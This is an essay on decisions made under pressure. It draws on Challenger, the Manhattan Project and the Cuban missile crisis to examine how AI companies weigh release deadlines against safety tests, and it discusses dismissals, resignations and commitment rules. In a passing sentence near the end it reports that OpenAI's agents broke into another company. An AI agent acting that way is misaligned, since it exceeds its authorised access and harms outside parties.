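*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that organisations become rigid under threat. People take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, while control moves to the top. The theory, which is based on earlier studies and not an experiment, predicts that rigidity helps when a threat is familiar and does harm when the situation is new.

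Later tests support only part of the theory. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) followed 24 groups through a management simulation and found that threatened groups used less information but did not concentrate control. Prospect theory, an account of choice under risk, seems to predict something different, because it holds that people facing losses often gamble to avoid them. The two ideas are compatible when a company answers a rival's launch by speeding up its existing plan, because it takes more risk while sticking to its routine.

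In some experiments, time pressure made people more cautious or more likely to repeat earlier choices. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with the least time chose the safer gambles and paid more attention to what they could lose. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure made people more cautious when only losses were at stake, but had no effect on risk-taking when only gains were at stake. Wu, Schulz, Pleskac and Speekenbrink (2022) found that people who had to choose quickly among options with unknown rewards explored less and repeated their earlier choices more often.

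The last result is the most relevant to AI, because halting usually means departing from a plan. But all these experiments used small stakes and deadlines measured in seconds. In the studies of gambles, the participants also knew the odds, whereas a safety team needs time to discover them.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold to hold back hot gas in one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the accident, published testimony about a conference call the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected a very cold night and advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle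 had flown.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

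Boisjoly testified that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, he said, the contractor had to prove that it was safe. The difference was decisive because the evidence was inconclusive, and inconclusive evidence leads to a delay if the launch must be proved safe but to a launch if it must be proved unsafe.

The evidence was also better than the people on the call realised. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those was at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That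 figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after the accident, but Thiokol and NASA already had the data that evening.

The NASA officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. The commission blamed this on faulty communication and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

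In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA and Thiokol had found damage to the seals on earlier flights, analysed it, and repeatedly classified it as an acceptable risk, a pattern she calls the normalisation of deviance. On her account, NASA's managers were following ordinary practice when they demanded numbers, and the engineers were contradicting their own earlier analyses without the data their profession expected. Long before that evening, schedules and budgets had shaped what everyone considered normal.

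Vaughan's long history explains why sincere people could see the launch as routine. It is a weaker excuse for Thiokol's managers leaving the engineers out of the final decision. Her account also implies that the problem is harder to fix, because a rule about which side had the burden of proof would not have helped much if both sides had already accepted damaged seals as normal.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

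Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued and nearly everyone working on it stayed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of that year. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls asking colleagues why they stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone the debate until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland and not to discuss his real reason, so his departure did not reveal his objection to his colleagues.

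In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". The memo is direct evidence that past spending made stopping politically dangerous.

The work continued partly through inertia, but also because the war with Japan was still going on. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, so the project still had a purpose when the original one disappeared. The scientists had not agreed in advance what they would do if Germany dropped out of the race, so nobody was forced to decide again when it did.

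On 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Leo Szilard completed a petition to President Truman with 70 signatures. The signatories asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Not everyone at their Chicago laboratory agreed. In a poll of 150 scientists there, 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.

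Truman never saw Szilard's petition. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, looked for evidence of illegal behaviour by Szilard. Saunders also points out that most of Congress did not know the project existed. Truman might well have ignored the petition if he had read it. His advisers were considering similar arguments from other scientists, so the fact that the petition never reached him is not enough to explain the decision.

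### How a blockade bought time in 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day his advisers talked mainly about air strikes. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for almost a week while they compared an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. On 21 October the general responsible for the air strike told him that it would destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. The next day Kennedy announced the blockade.

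The blockade kept further weapons out of Cuba and left the other options open. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he had been forced to act within 24 hours, he would probably not have "chosen as prudently as we finally did". Later evidence supports him, because it shows that an invasion would have been more dangerous than almost anyone in Washington knew. The Soviet force in Cuba was about four times as large as American intelligence had estimated, and it had short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invading army.

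Waiting gave Kennedy time to learn and negotiate, but it also brought new risks. Soviet crews kept working on the missiles, and on 27 October a Soviet battery shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. The same day, American ships enforcing the blockade dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some later accounts its captain considered firing it.

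### What carries over to AI companies

The burden of proof is the part of this case that applies most directly to AI. Tests of an AI model are usually as inconclusive as the data on the seals, so the outcome depends heavily on what the company does when it isn't sure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a model as dangerous when they could not rule out that it was, which puts the burden on those who want to go ahead. How well this policy works depends on whether the company is willing to keep to it when a launch is a few days away.

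A company that has released twenty models without a disaster may also come to treat small warnings as routine. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff chose to let the agents' test run continue after an alert. That choice resembles the early decisions about the seals, but one misjudged alert doesn't prove that OpenAI had got used to such warnings.

Waiting could set an AI company back much more than it would have set back NASA. Challenger could have flown on a warmer day with little lost, but a dangerous AI model may need months of new research before it is safe, while rivals keep working. However, a company can withdraw a chatbot after release, which NASA could not do with a shuttle after launch.

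The Manhattan Project had a clear opponent whose failure the Allies could confirm. Competition between AI companies has no such end point, since there is always another model to build and usually another rival. This makes it even easier for companies to keep going after their original reason has gone.

Kennedy could also use the navy to keep the situation from changing while he thought, a power no chief executive has. OpenAI, for example, cannot stop Anthropic from training a model. The nearest equivalent is a limited release, in which a few trusted customers use the model while testing continues. This gains useful time only if testers can still change the outcome. A company that waits a week without further testing only delays its launch, whereas Kennedy's advisers used their week to compare options.

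All three decisions are famous because the stakes were very high, so they are not evidence of how often organisations ignore warnings. Many projects end when someone raises a good objection, but historians rarely write about them.

### Contracts, investors and stock-market listings

AI developers need to pay for computing years in advance. Benzinga reports that Sam Altman did not dispute a figure of $1.4 trillion for OpenAI's investment in infrastructure, though he said it would cover "a very long period of time". He also said that revenue roughly tracks the company's computing capacity. If growth slows, a company can owe payments it planned to cover with revenue from products it hasn't released.

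Such contracts affect long delays much more than short ones. Suppose a company has 10 in cash, earns 3 a month from existing products and must pay 5 a month for computing. It loses 2 a month, so it can wait five months for its next model. If it had promised to pay only 3.5 a month, it could wait 20 months. The payments fall due whether or not it launches, so they add nothing to the cost of one more week of tests. But a six-month halt would bankrupt the company paying 5 a month, and its expected loss from delay, L, rises steeply as its cash runs out. The short delays that AI companies accepted in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, although they don't prove that contracts were the reason.

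A company bound by computing contracts can still use the computers to serve existing models or study safety, and it may be able to rent out the rest. Saunders considers it unrealistic for a developer to close its laboratory, but realistic to stop making models more capable and work on making them more reliable. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was of this kind, since it kept selling its products.

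Investors outside the companies also have a stake. In September 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on those shares. A halt would not wipe out their value, so the likely loss is much smaller than these figures. Berkowitz suggests the real choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". Still, the amount of wealth exposed helps explain why a government might hesitate to order a halt.

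A stock-market listing adds regular deadlines. When Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing is similarly easy to cut, because customers may not notice for a long time. A listing can also help safety, since US law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks.

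OpenAI has changed its mind about going public more than once. In 2023 Altman ruled out a listing because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). By January 2026 OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to list before Anthropic, in the fourth quarter (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). It later filed a prospectus, but in an interview released on 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do that work better as a private company.

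There were also good business reasons to wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* had already reported that OpenAI was burning cash and that Anthropic was growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, according to ThePrint, so investors might have valued OpenAI less than it hoped. Worry about either safety or the share price would have led a company to postpone, so outsiders can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

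Whatever the motive, postponing removed one deadline from a year in which OpenAI was repairing its security. But the company still has to raise money from private investors, who also expect a return.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

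The three gave different accounts of why they were fired, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

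On 8 October they published a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press or done anything wrong in their contact with METR. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that they feared OpenAI would use the case to end or restrict METR's work. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety examiners work inside it.

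OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

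Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the evidence from the investigation. A company that holds dangerous technology has to protect its secrets, and safety staff can break the rules like anyone else. But OpenAI's explanation is too general to check. It would be more convincing if the company had shown an independent body the specific violations and how it had treated other employees who did the same. The researchers also have an interest in describing the dismissals as retaliation.

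Both sides could also be partly right, but the effect on dissent depends on what the remaining staff believe. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a vague explanation leaves them to guess what was prohibited, so they may avoid legitimate conversations with outside examiners.

The researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Because they sent it to these bodies and also published it, the letter was much harder to lose than Szilard's petition. This did not guarantee an answer, and the Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

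Saunders describes an earlier case in which dissent at OpenAI worked. The first draft of the Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the most dangerous level. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment to reduce the risk first. Saunders later resigned, partly because the chief executive could still overrule the advisers. He also objected to agreements that could strip departing staff of millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew those terms after they became public. His account is several years old and comes from a critic, but he credits OpenAI where it listened to staff.

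An employee can often influence a general rule when nothing is at stake. It is harder to raise an objection that would delay a product, and harder still after just watching three people lose their jobs. The most useful evidence for an outsider would be a record of the objections that reached the leadership and the reasons it gave for accepting or rejecting each one.

### Slow laws and fast decisions

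If dissent fails inside a company, a law could still require outside approval for a dangerous model, but such laws take years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thinks even the measures governments were beginning to consider were at least a year behind the technology.

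The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add such rules after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. These rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. A developer that releases a major model every four months would make about 16 release decisions in that time.

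The leaders of a few companies make the decision until a law gives it to someone else, and they make it while they have contracts to pay, investors to satisfy and staff who have spent months on the product. These leaders also have the best access to the evidence, so a legislature that waits for proof of danger may depend on their companies to provide it.

Amodei admits that slowness often serves a purpose. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew how the risks would appear or how to test for them, and a detailed law could have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing for the most powerful models, and he wants the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. He leads one of the companies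 that such a law would regulate, so legislators have reason to check whether it would also burden smaller competitors.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a government can easily control a technology early on, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and it is hard to control. AI makes the dilemma worse, because the period in which legislators know enough and can still act easily may be shorter than the time they need to pass a law.

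A president can act faster than Congress by issuing an executive order, but the next president can cancel it. A voluntary agreement such as the White House accord of September 2026 is also quick because it needs no vote in Congress, but without that vote, the executives who signed it still make the final decision about a release.

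## Giving up, being dominated by pressure, and resisting it

When the leaders of an AI company yield to pressure over a release, critics may accuse them of giving up on safety. Giving up can mean leaving the field, accepting a loss of competitive position, or no longer trying to change the outcome. People who leave the field or let a rival get ahead may be trying as hard as ever to prevent a disaster. Pressure can also dominate a company that keeps its safety aims, testers and committees but makes the same decisions it would have made without them.

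### One worrying test and five responses

Suppose a lab plans to release a model next week, the same week as its main rival. A test suggests that the lab's model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but the testers need four more weeks to be sure. The table shows what five labs would do, and what each would have done if the test had come out differently.

| What the lab does | After a clean test | After the worrying test | After proof of danger |
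|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the field | Releases on time | Cancels the model and stops building frontier models | Cancels the model and stops building frontier models |
| Accepts a loss of position | Releases on time | Waits four weeks while the rival wins customers | Waits until it has a fix |
| Compromises | Releases on time | Releases on time, but blocks questions about viruses | Waits until it has a fix |
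| Lets pressure dominate | Releases on time | Releases on time, with a full risk report | Releases on time, with a longer risk report |
| Stops trying | Releases on time | Releases on time, and nobody objects | Releases on time, and nobody objects |

After the worrying test, the compromising lab and the dominated lab both launch on the same day as the rival. The dominated lab might even block the same questions, if it had always planned to. They differ in how they would have responded to proof of danger, which outsiders can't see.

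A lab dominated by pressure and a lab that has given up release the same models at the same time, but they would respond differently if a rival postponed its launch by two months. The dominated lab would probably use the time to finish its tests, because its staff still want to know the results, while the lab that has given up would have no use for it. A dominated lab can therefore recover quickly once competition eases, though until then its reports may reassure outsiders more than they should.

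### Two researchers who left

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

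After leaving the industry, Coxon kept trying to change it. He asked researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on because "it's happening anyway". He also thought that agreements between US companies had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Rotblat, by contrast, had left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why.

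Coxon's resignation is better evidence of what he believed than of what Anthropic had done. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

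Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. They disagree mainly about whether a worried person does more good inside such a company or outside it.

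William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams and tried to change the company before he left. He proposed ideas to its leaders and felt that they ignored him, although they did accept one objection to their draft safety framework. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, Saunders lost trust in the leaders and in the board's ability to govern. He had meant to leave quietly, but the agreements that penalised departing staff for criticism destroyed his remaining trust. He advises people who are cut off from information and influence, and who have no way to hold the leaders accountable, that leaving is probably the safest default.

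That advice is sound for someone who has run out of ways to help. It is riskier as a general rule, because the resignations could leave nobody to object to a launch. In the example, the lab's head of testing could resign over the worrying result, but she might delay the release more effectively by refusing to sign the risk report.

### Glover's weapons scientist

Coxon's description of Anthropic contains the old argument that if we do not build it, someone worse will. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a similar argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In Glover's example, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He thinks his country should not do such research, but he knows that if he refuses, someone else will accept. Glover points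 out that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could make the same excuse, since someone else can always be found to do the job.

Glover nevertheless takes the argument seriously, because it is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper, explains that he accepts that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he tries to show that such actions are less common than people think.

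One mistake is to count a small share of a harm as zero. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but every villager still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch, as before. A lab that cuts a week of testing and calls the effect on the industry negligible may be making the same mistake.

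Glover finds the question "What if everyone did that?" less convincing. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts. It then becomes "What if every scientist accepted such a job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing would change. If the question leaves out what others will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous. A state might disarm because it would be good if every state did, and be destroyed because it was the only one. Opponents of a unilateral pause in AI development make much the same objection.

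Glover finds the side effects of the scientist's choice a better reason to refuse:

- He could do useful research instead, which the other applicants might have no wish to do.
- Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research if he turns it down on principle.
- He can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

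These effects are not always decisive. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in accepting. He also describes spirals, in which one person's choice influences the next person's. A vote for a small party can encourage others to vote for it at the next election, while a poor result drives supporters away.

Near the end of the paper, Glover considers whether to keep the conclusion secret. If many people believed that an action is harmless when it makes no difference, they would use this to excuse terrible things. An AI company that defends its work in public cannot keep its reasoning secret, and every rival can use the same defence.

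### Objections from Williams and Parfit

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, needs work to support his family. If he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, it will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously, so George would make the world slightly safer by accepting. Williams doubted that this could settle what George should do, because that reasoning treats his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation. Coxon's refusal to take part in a race he considered reckless is similar, whatever effect it had on the race.

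Derek Parfit took up Glover's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed someone. Parfit concluded that an action can be wrong because it belongs to a set of actions that together do harm. By this reasoning, none of three equally careless developers could escape blame by pointing to the other two. The argument is weaker against a developer like George, whose involvement does reduce the danger.

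Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that when many small actions add up to a harm, one of them must trigger it, so each has some chance of being decisive. Julia Nefsky objected that he had not shown that every such harm has a trigger. Kagan's argument is fairly strong for AI, since a disaster could well begin with one particular model.

### What the argument needs to be sound

George and Glover's scientist each compete for a single post, so whoever takes it keeps someone else out. A lab that launches a model usually doesn't keep other models off the market. Suppose the rival's model carries a 10% risk of disaster and the lab's carries 6%. If the lab's launch kept the rival's model off the market, the risk would fall from 10% to 6%. If both models go on sale and the risks are independent, the risk rises to 15.4% (1 − 0.90 × 0.94). The lab's launch therefore reduces the risk only if it has a better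 than 57% chance of keeping the rival's model off the market, which is very unlikely when the rival's release is a week away.

The lab could answer that it helps in other ways, such as setting a good example or using its model to defend against attacks. These benefits are possible, but they depend much more on the lab being in the field than on it launching next week. A lab that waits four weeks can still publish its research and advise legislators. To justify the launch date, it would have to show that it would lose much of its influence by waiting.

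The rival also has to be worse by a wide enough margin. If the rival's model really carries a 7% risk instead of 10%, the lab needs an 85% chance of displacing it, so a small error in judging the rival can reverse the conclusion.

Even if all these claims hold, the argument sets no limit on the lab's risk, because it compares the lab only with its rival. Suppose the lab's rule is to stay one percentage point safer than the competition. If the rival's risk rises from 10% to 40%, the rule lets the lab's risk rise from 9% to 39%. At each step the lab can truthfully claim to be the safer of the two. The rival may distrust the lab in turn and follow the same rule.

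A stopping condition ends this sequence. It can be an absolute limit, such as refusing to release any model with an estimated risk above 5%, or it can depend on the race, such as whether the rival adopts equally strong safeguards. Amodei offers a much vaguer condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition includes no test result that would change his mind and no one outside the company to judge the question. In the example, the lab could still launch next week under this condition, since one uncertain result need not change anyone's belief that safe AI is possible.

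Nate Soares, who writes online as So8res, has no confident view on whether it is moral to build such a technology more safely than a competitor would. But So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Whether a company is doing this is a useful test of whether it has stopped trying. A lab that launches next week because it has no choice should at least be asking the rival and the government for an arrangement that would give it a choice.

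### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei defends staying competitive mainly by arguing that a careful company can raise standards across the industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and in Glover's terms he is trying to start an upward spiral. Other companies can copy the careful company's published safety methods, and good practices attract talented people. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

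Amodei adds that this is not a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

His evidence about recruiting is plausible, but it comes from his own experience and he has an interest in the conclusion. The spread of outside scrutiny is easier to check. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord later in September 2026 advocated similar steps for the industry. This fits his account, although several incidents that summer had also given the government its own reasons to act.

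In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's "top" standard "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company draws others into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. Since Amodei accepts that the method also works from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason to be first. He also worries that candidates may cite a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which could mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

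A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be right. If three developers each have an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 27%. A fourth developer then joins and sets a safer example. If its example brings all four to a 6% risk, the total falls to 22%. If it brings them only to 9%, the total rises to 31%. The newcomer lowers the total risk only if it brings everyone's risk below about 7.6%, a cut of roughly a quarter, and the cut must be larger if its presence also speeds up the others.

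Even the successful case leaves a 22% chance of disaster. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks good if careful operations and sincere concern for safety are enough to solve alignment, but that prospects are grim for everyone if alignment is much harder than that. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and better recruiting data would not settle that.

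### How needing to win affects the view of rivals

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in late November 2026. Zarkesh (2026) believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company recruits altruistic people. He worries that staff who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

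The same belief can distort how they see competitors. Anthropic justifies its work at the frontier largely by its distrust of the alternatives, so a more favorable view of OpenAI would weaken the case for its own speed. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. He noticed a similar bias in himself. He was proud of his work and found it deeply uncomfortable to consider that it might have made the world worse, and he did not see the full extent of his bias until he had left.

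In the earlier example, this bias would lead the lab to put the rival's risk at 10% when it is really 7%. No test of the lab's own model could correct the mistake. The lab could follow its safety procedures perfectly and still let pressure dominate, because the pressure distorts its judgment of the rival.

Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to research AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also believes that Anthropic accelerated the race, put more pressure on OpenAI and Google, and hampered cooperation through its hostile view of competitors and China. Glover thought people overlook side effects like these.

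Coxon had similarly told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. But two former employees are a small and unrepresentative sample, since people who found the distrust reasonable had less cause to leave. Distrust can also be accurate. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Zarkesh's argument requires only that Anthropic would find it hard to notice if OpenAI became trustworthy, so it could hold even if OpenAI is not trustworthy now.

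His main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text that companies normally keep secret. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, because the figures could help companies agree on a common pace. He also allows that OpenAI may favour such a measure because it would benefit commercially. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, he criticised Amodei for giving an important OpenAI safety disclosure only one sentence, and argued that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. This is a problem for the Race to the Top, which works only if other companies are willing to copy Anthropic.

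### What outsiders can observe

To tell principled compromise from domination, an outsider needs evidence of what a company would have done after a different result. Publishing a stopping condition in advance provides some evidence. In the example, the lab could announce before testing that it will delay the release if untrained volunteers using the model complete more than a stated share of the steps towards making a virus. If the volunteers exceed that share and the lab launches anyway, everyone can see that it broke its commitment. A promise to stop if the risk becomes "unacceptable" can't be checked this way.

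Changes to a condition are also informative, especially when the condition is about to constrain the company. Zarkesh lists two cases in which he thinks competition led Anthropic to compromise on its safety policies. It removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store business customers' data. A company can have good reasons to drop a rule that no longer works, but outsiders should be more suspicious if it replaces a specific rule with a vaguer one, or if every revision makes launching easier.

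A sacrifice is good evidence that a lab is principled only when a lab dominated by pressure would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an outsider considers it equally likely that a lab is principled or dominated. After a worrying test, a principled lab would delay for a month in 60% of cases. A dominated lab would do so in 10%, for unrelated reasons such as a software fault. If the lab delays for a month, the outsider should raise the probability that it is principled from 50% to 86%. But a dominated lab may well delay for two days to look careful. If it would do so in 50% of cases, and a principled lab in 60%, a two-day delay should raise the probability only to 55%.

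The motive for making a sacrifice can also be unclear. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside. In *I Agree With Jacob*, published on 13 September, paddo (2026) complained that Amodei's public agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", because the essay Amodei had published the day before proposed a slower pace and not a halt. That judgement looks weaker now, since by late November, as Zarkesh acknowledges, Anthropic had brought in outside evaluators, delayed a pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

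A company that reverses a decision because of a test result gives stronger evidence of resisting pressure than one that only makes a sacrifice, because the reversal connects its choice to the finding. Anthropic's week of extra testing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and OpenAI's hold on some of its work on Astra are both reversals of this kind. They make it unlikely that pressure dominated every decision at either company, but they don't show what either would do if a finding called for a six-month delay.

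Outsiders can also ask what decision-makers would lose by stopping. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. He acknowledged that his incentives might still be distorted. A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, since his work might one day require him to judge that a model was unsafe to train or release. Refusing shares would remove one source of bias, though a person without them can still want to protect friends, a reputation or years of work. If a company disclosed how much its decision-makers stood to lose from a long delay, outsiders could better judge how much to rely on their assurances.

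## What one company or official can do in advance

People who expect to make decisions under pressure can prepare by giving up a financial stake in the outcome or by promising publicly to stop if a test turns out badly. Such promises have a mixed record in AI, because companies made them when stopping seemed to require little sacrifice and loosened them as the sacrifice grew. A company is more likely to keep a promise if it can't rewrite it quickly and if outsiders can tell when the conditions for stopping have been met.

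### Why early promises are hard to keep

Let K be what a decision-maker expects to lose by breaking a promise to stop, such as the trust of customers or of staff who joined because of it. The decision-maker then stops if

r × C + K > L, or equivalently r > (L − K) / C.

Suppose a test puts the risk of disaster at 10%, a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and delay would do 30. The expected harm from going ahead is 10, which is 20 less than the harm from delay, so the company keeps its promise to stop only if K, the penalty for breaking it, exceeds 20. If K is 21, the company stops when the risk is above 9%, whereas without a penalty it would stop only above 30%.

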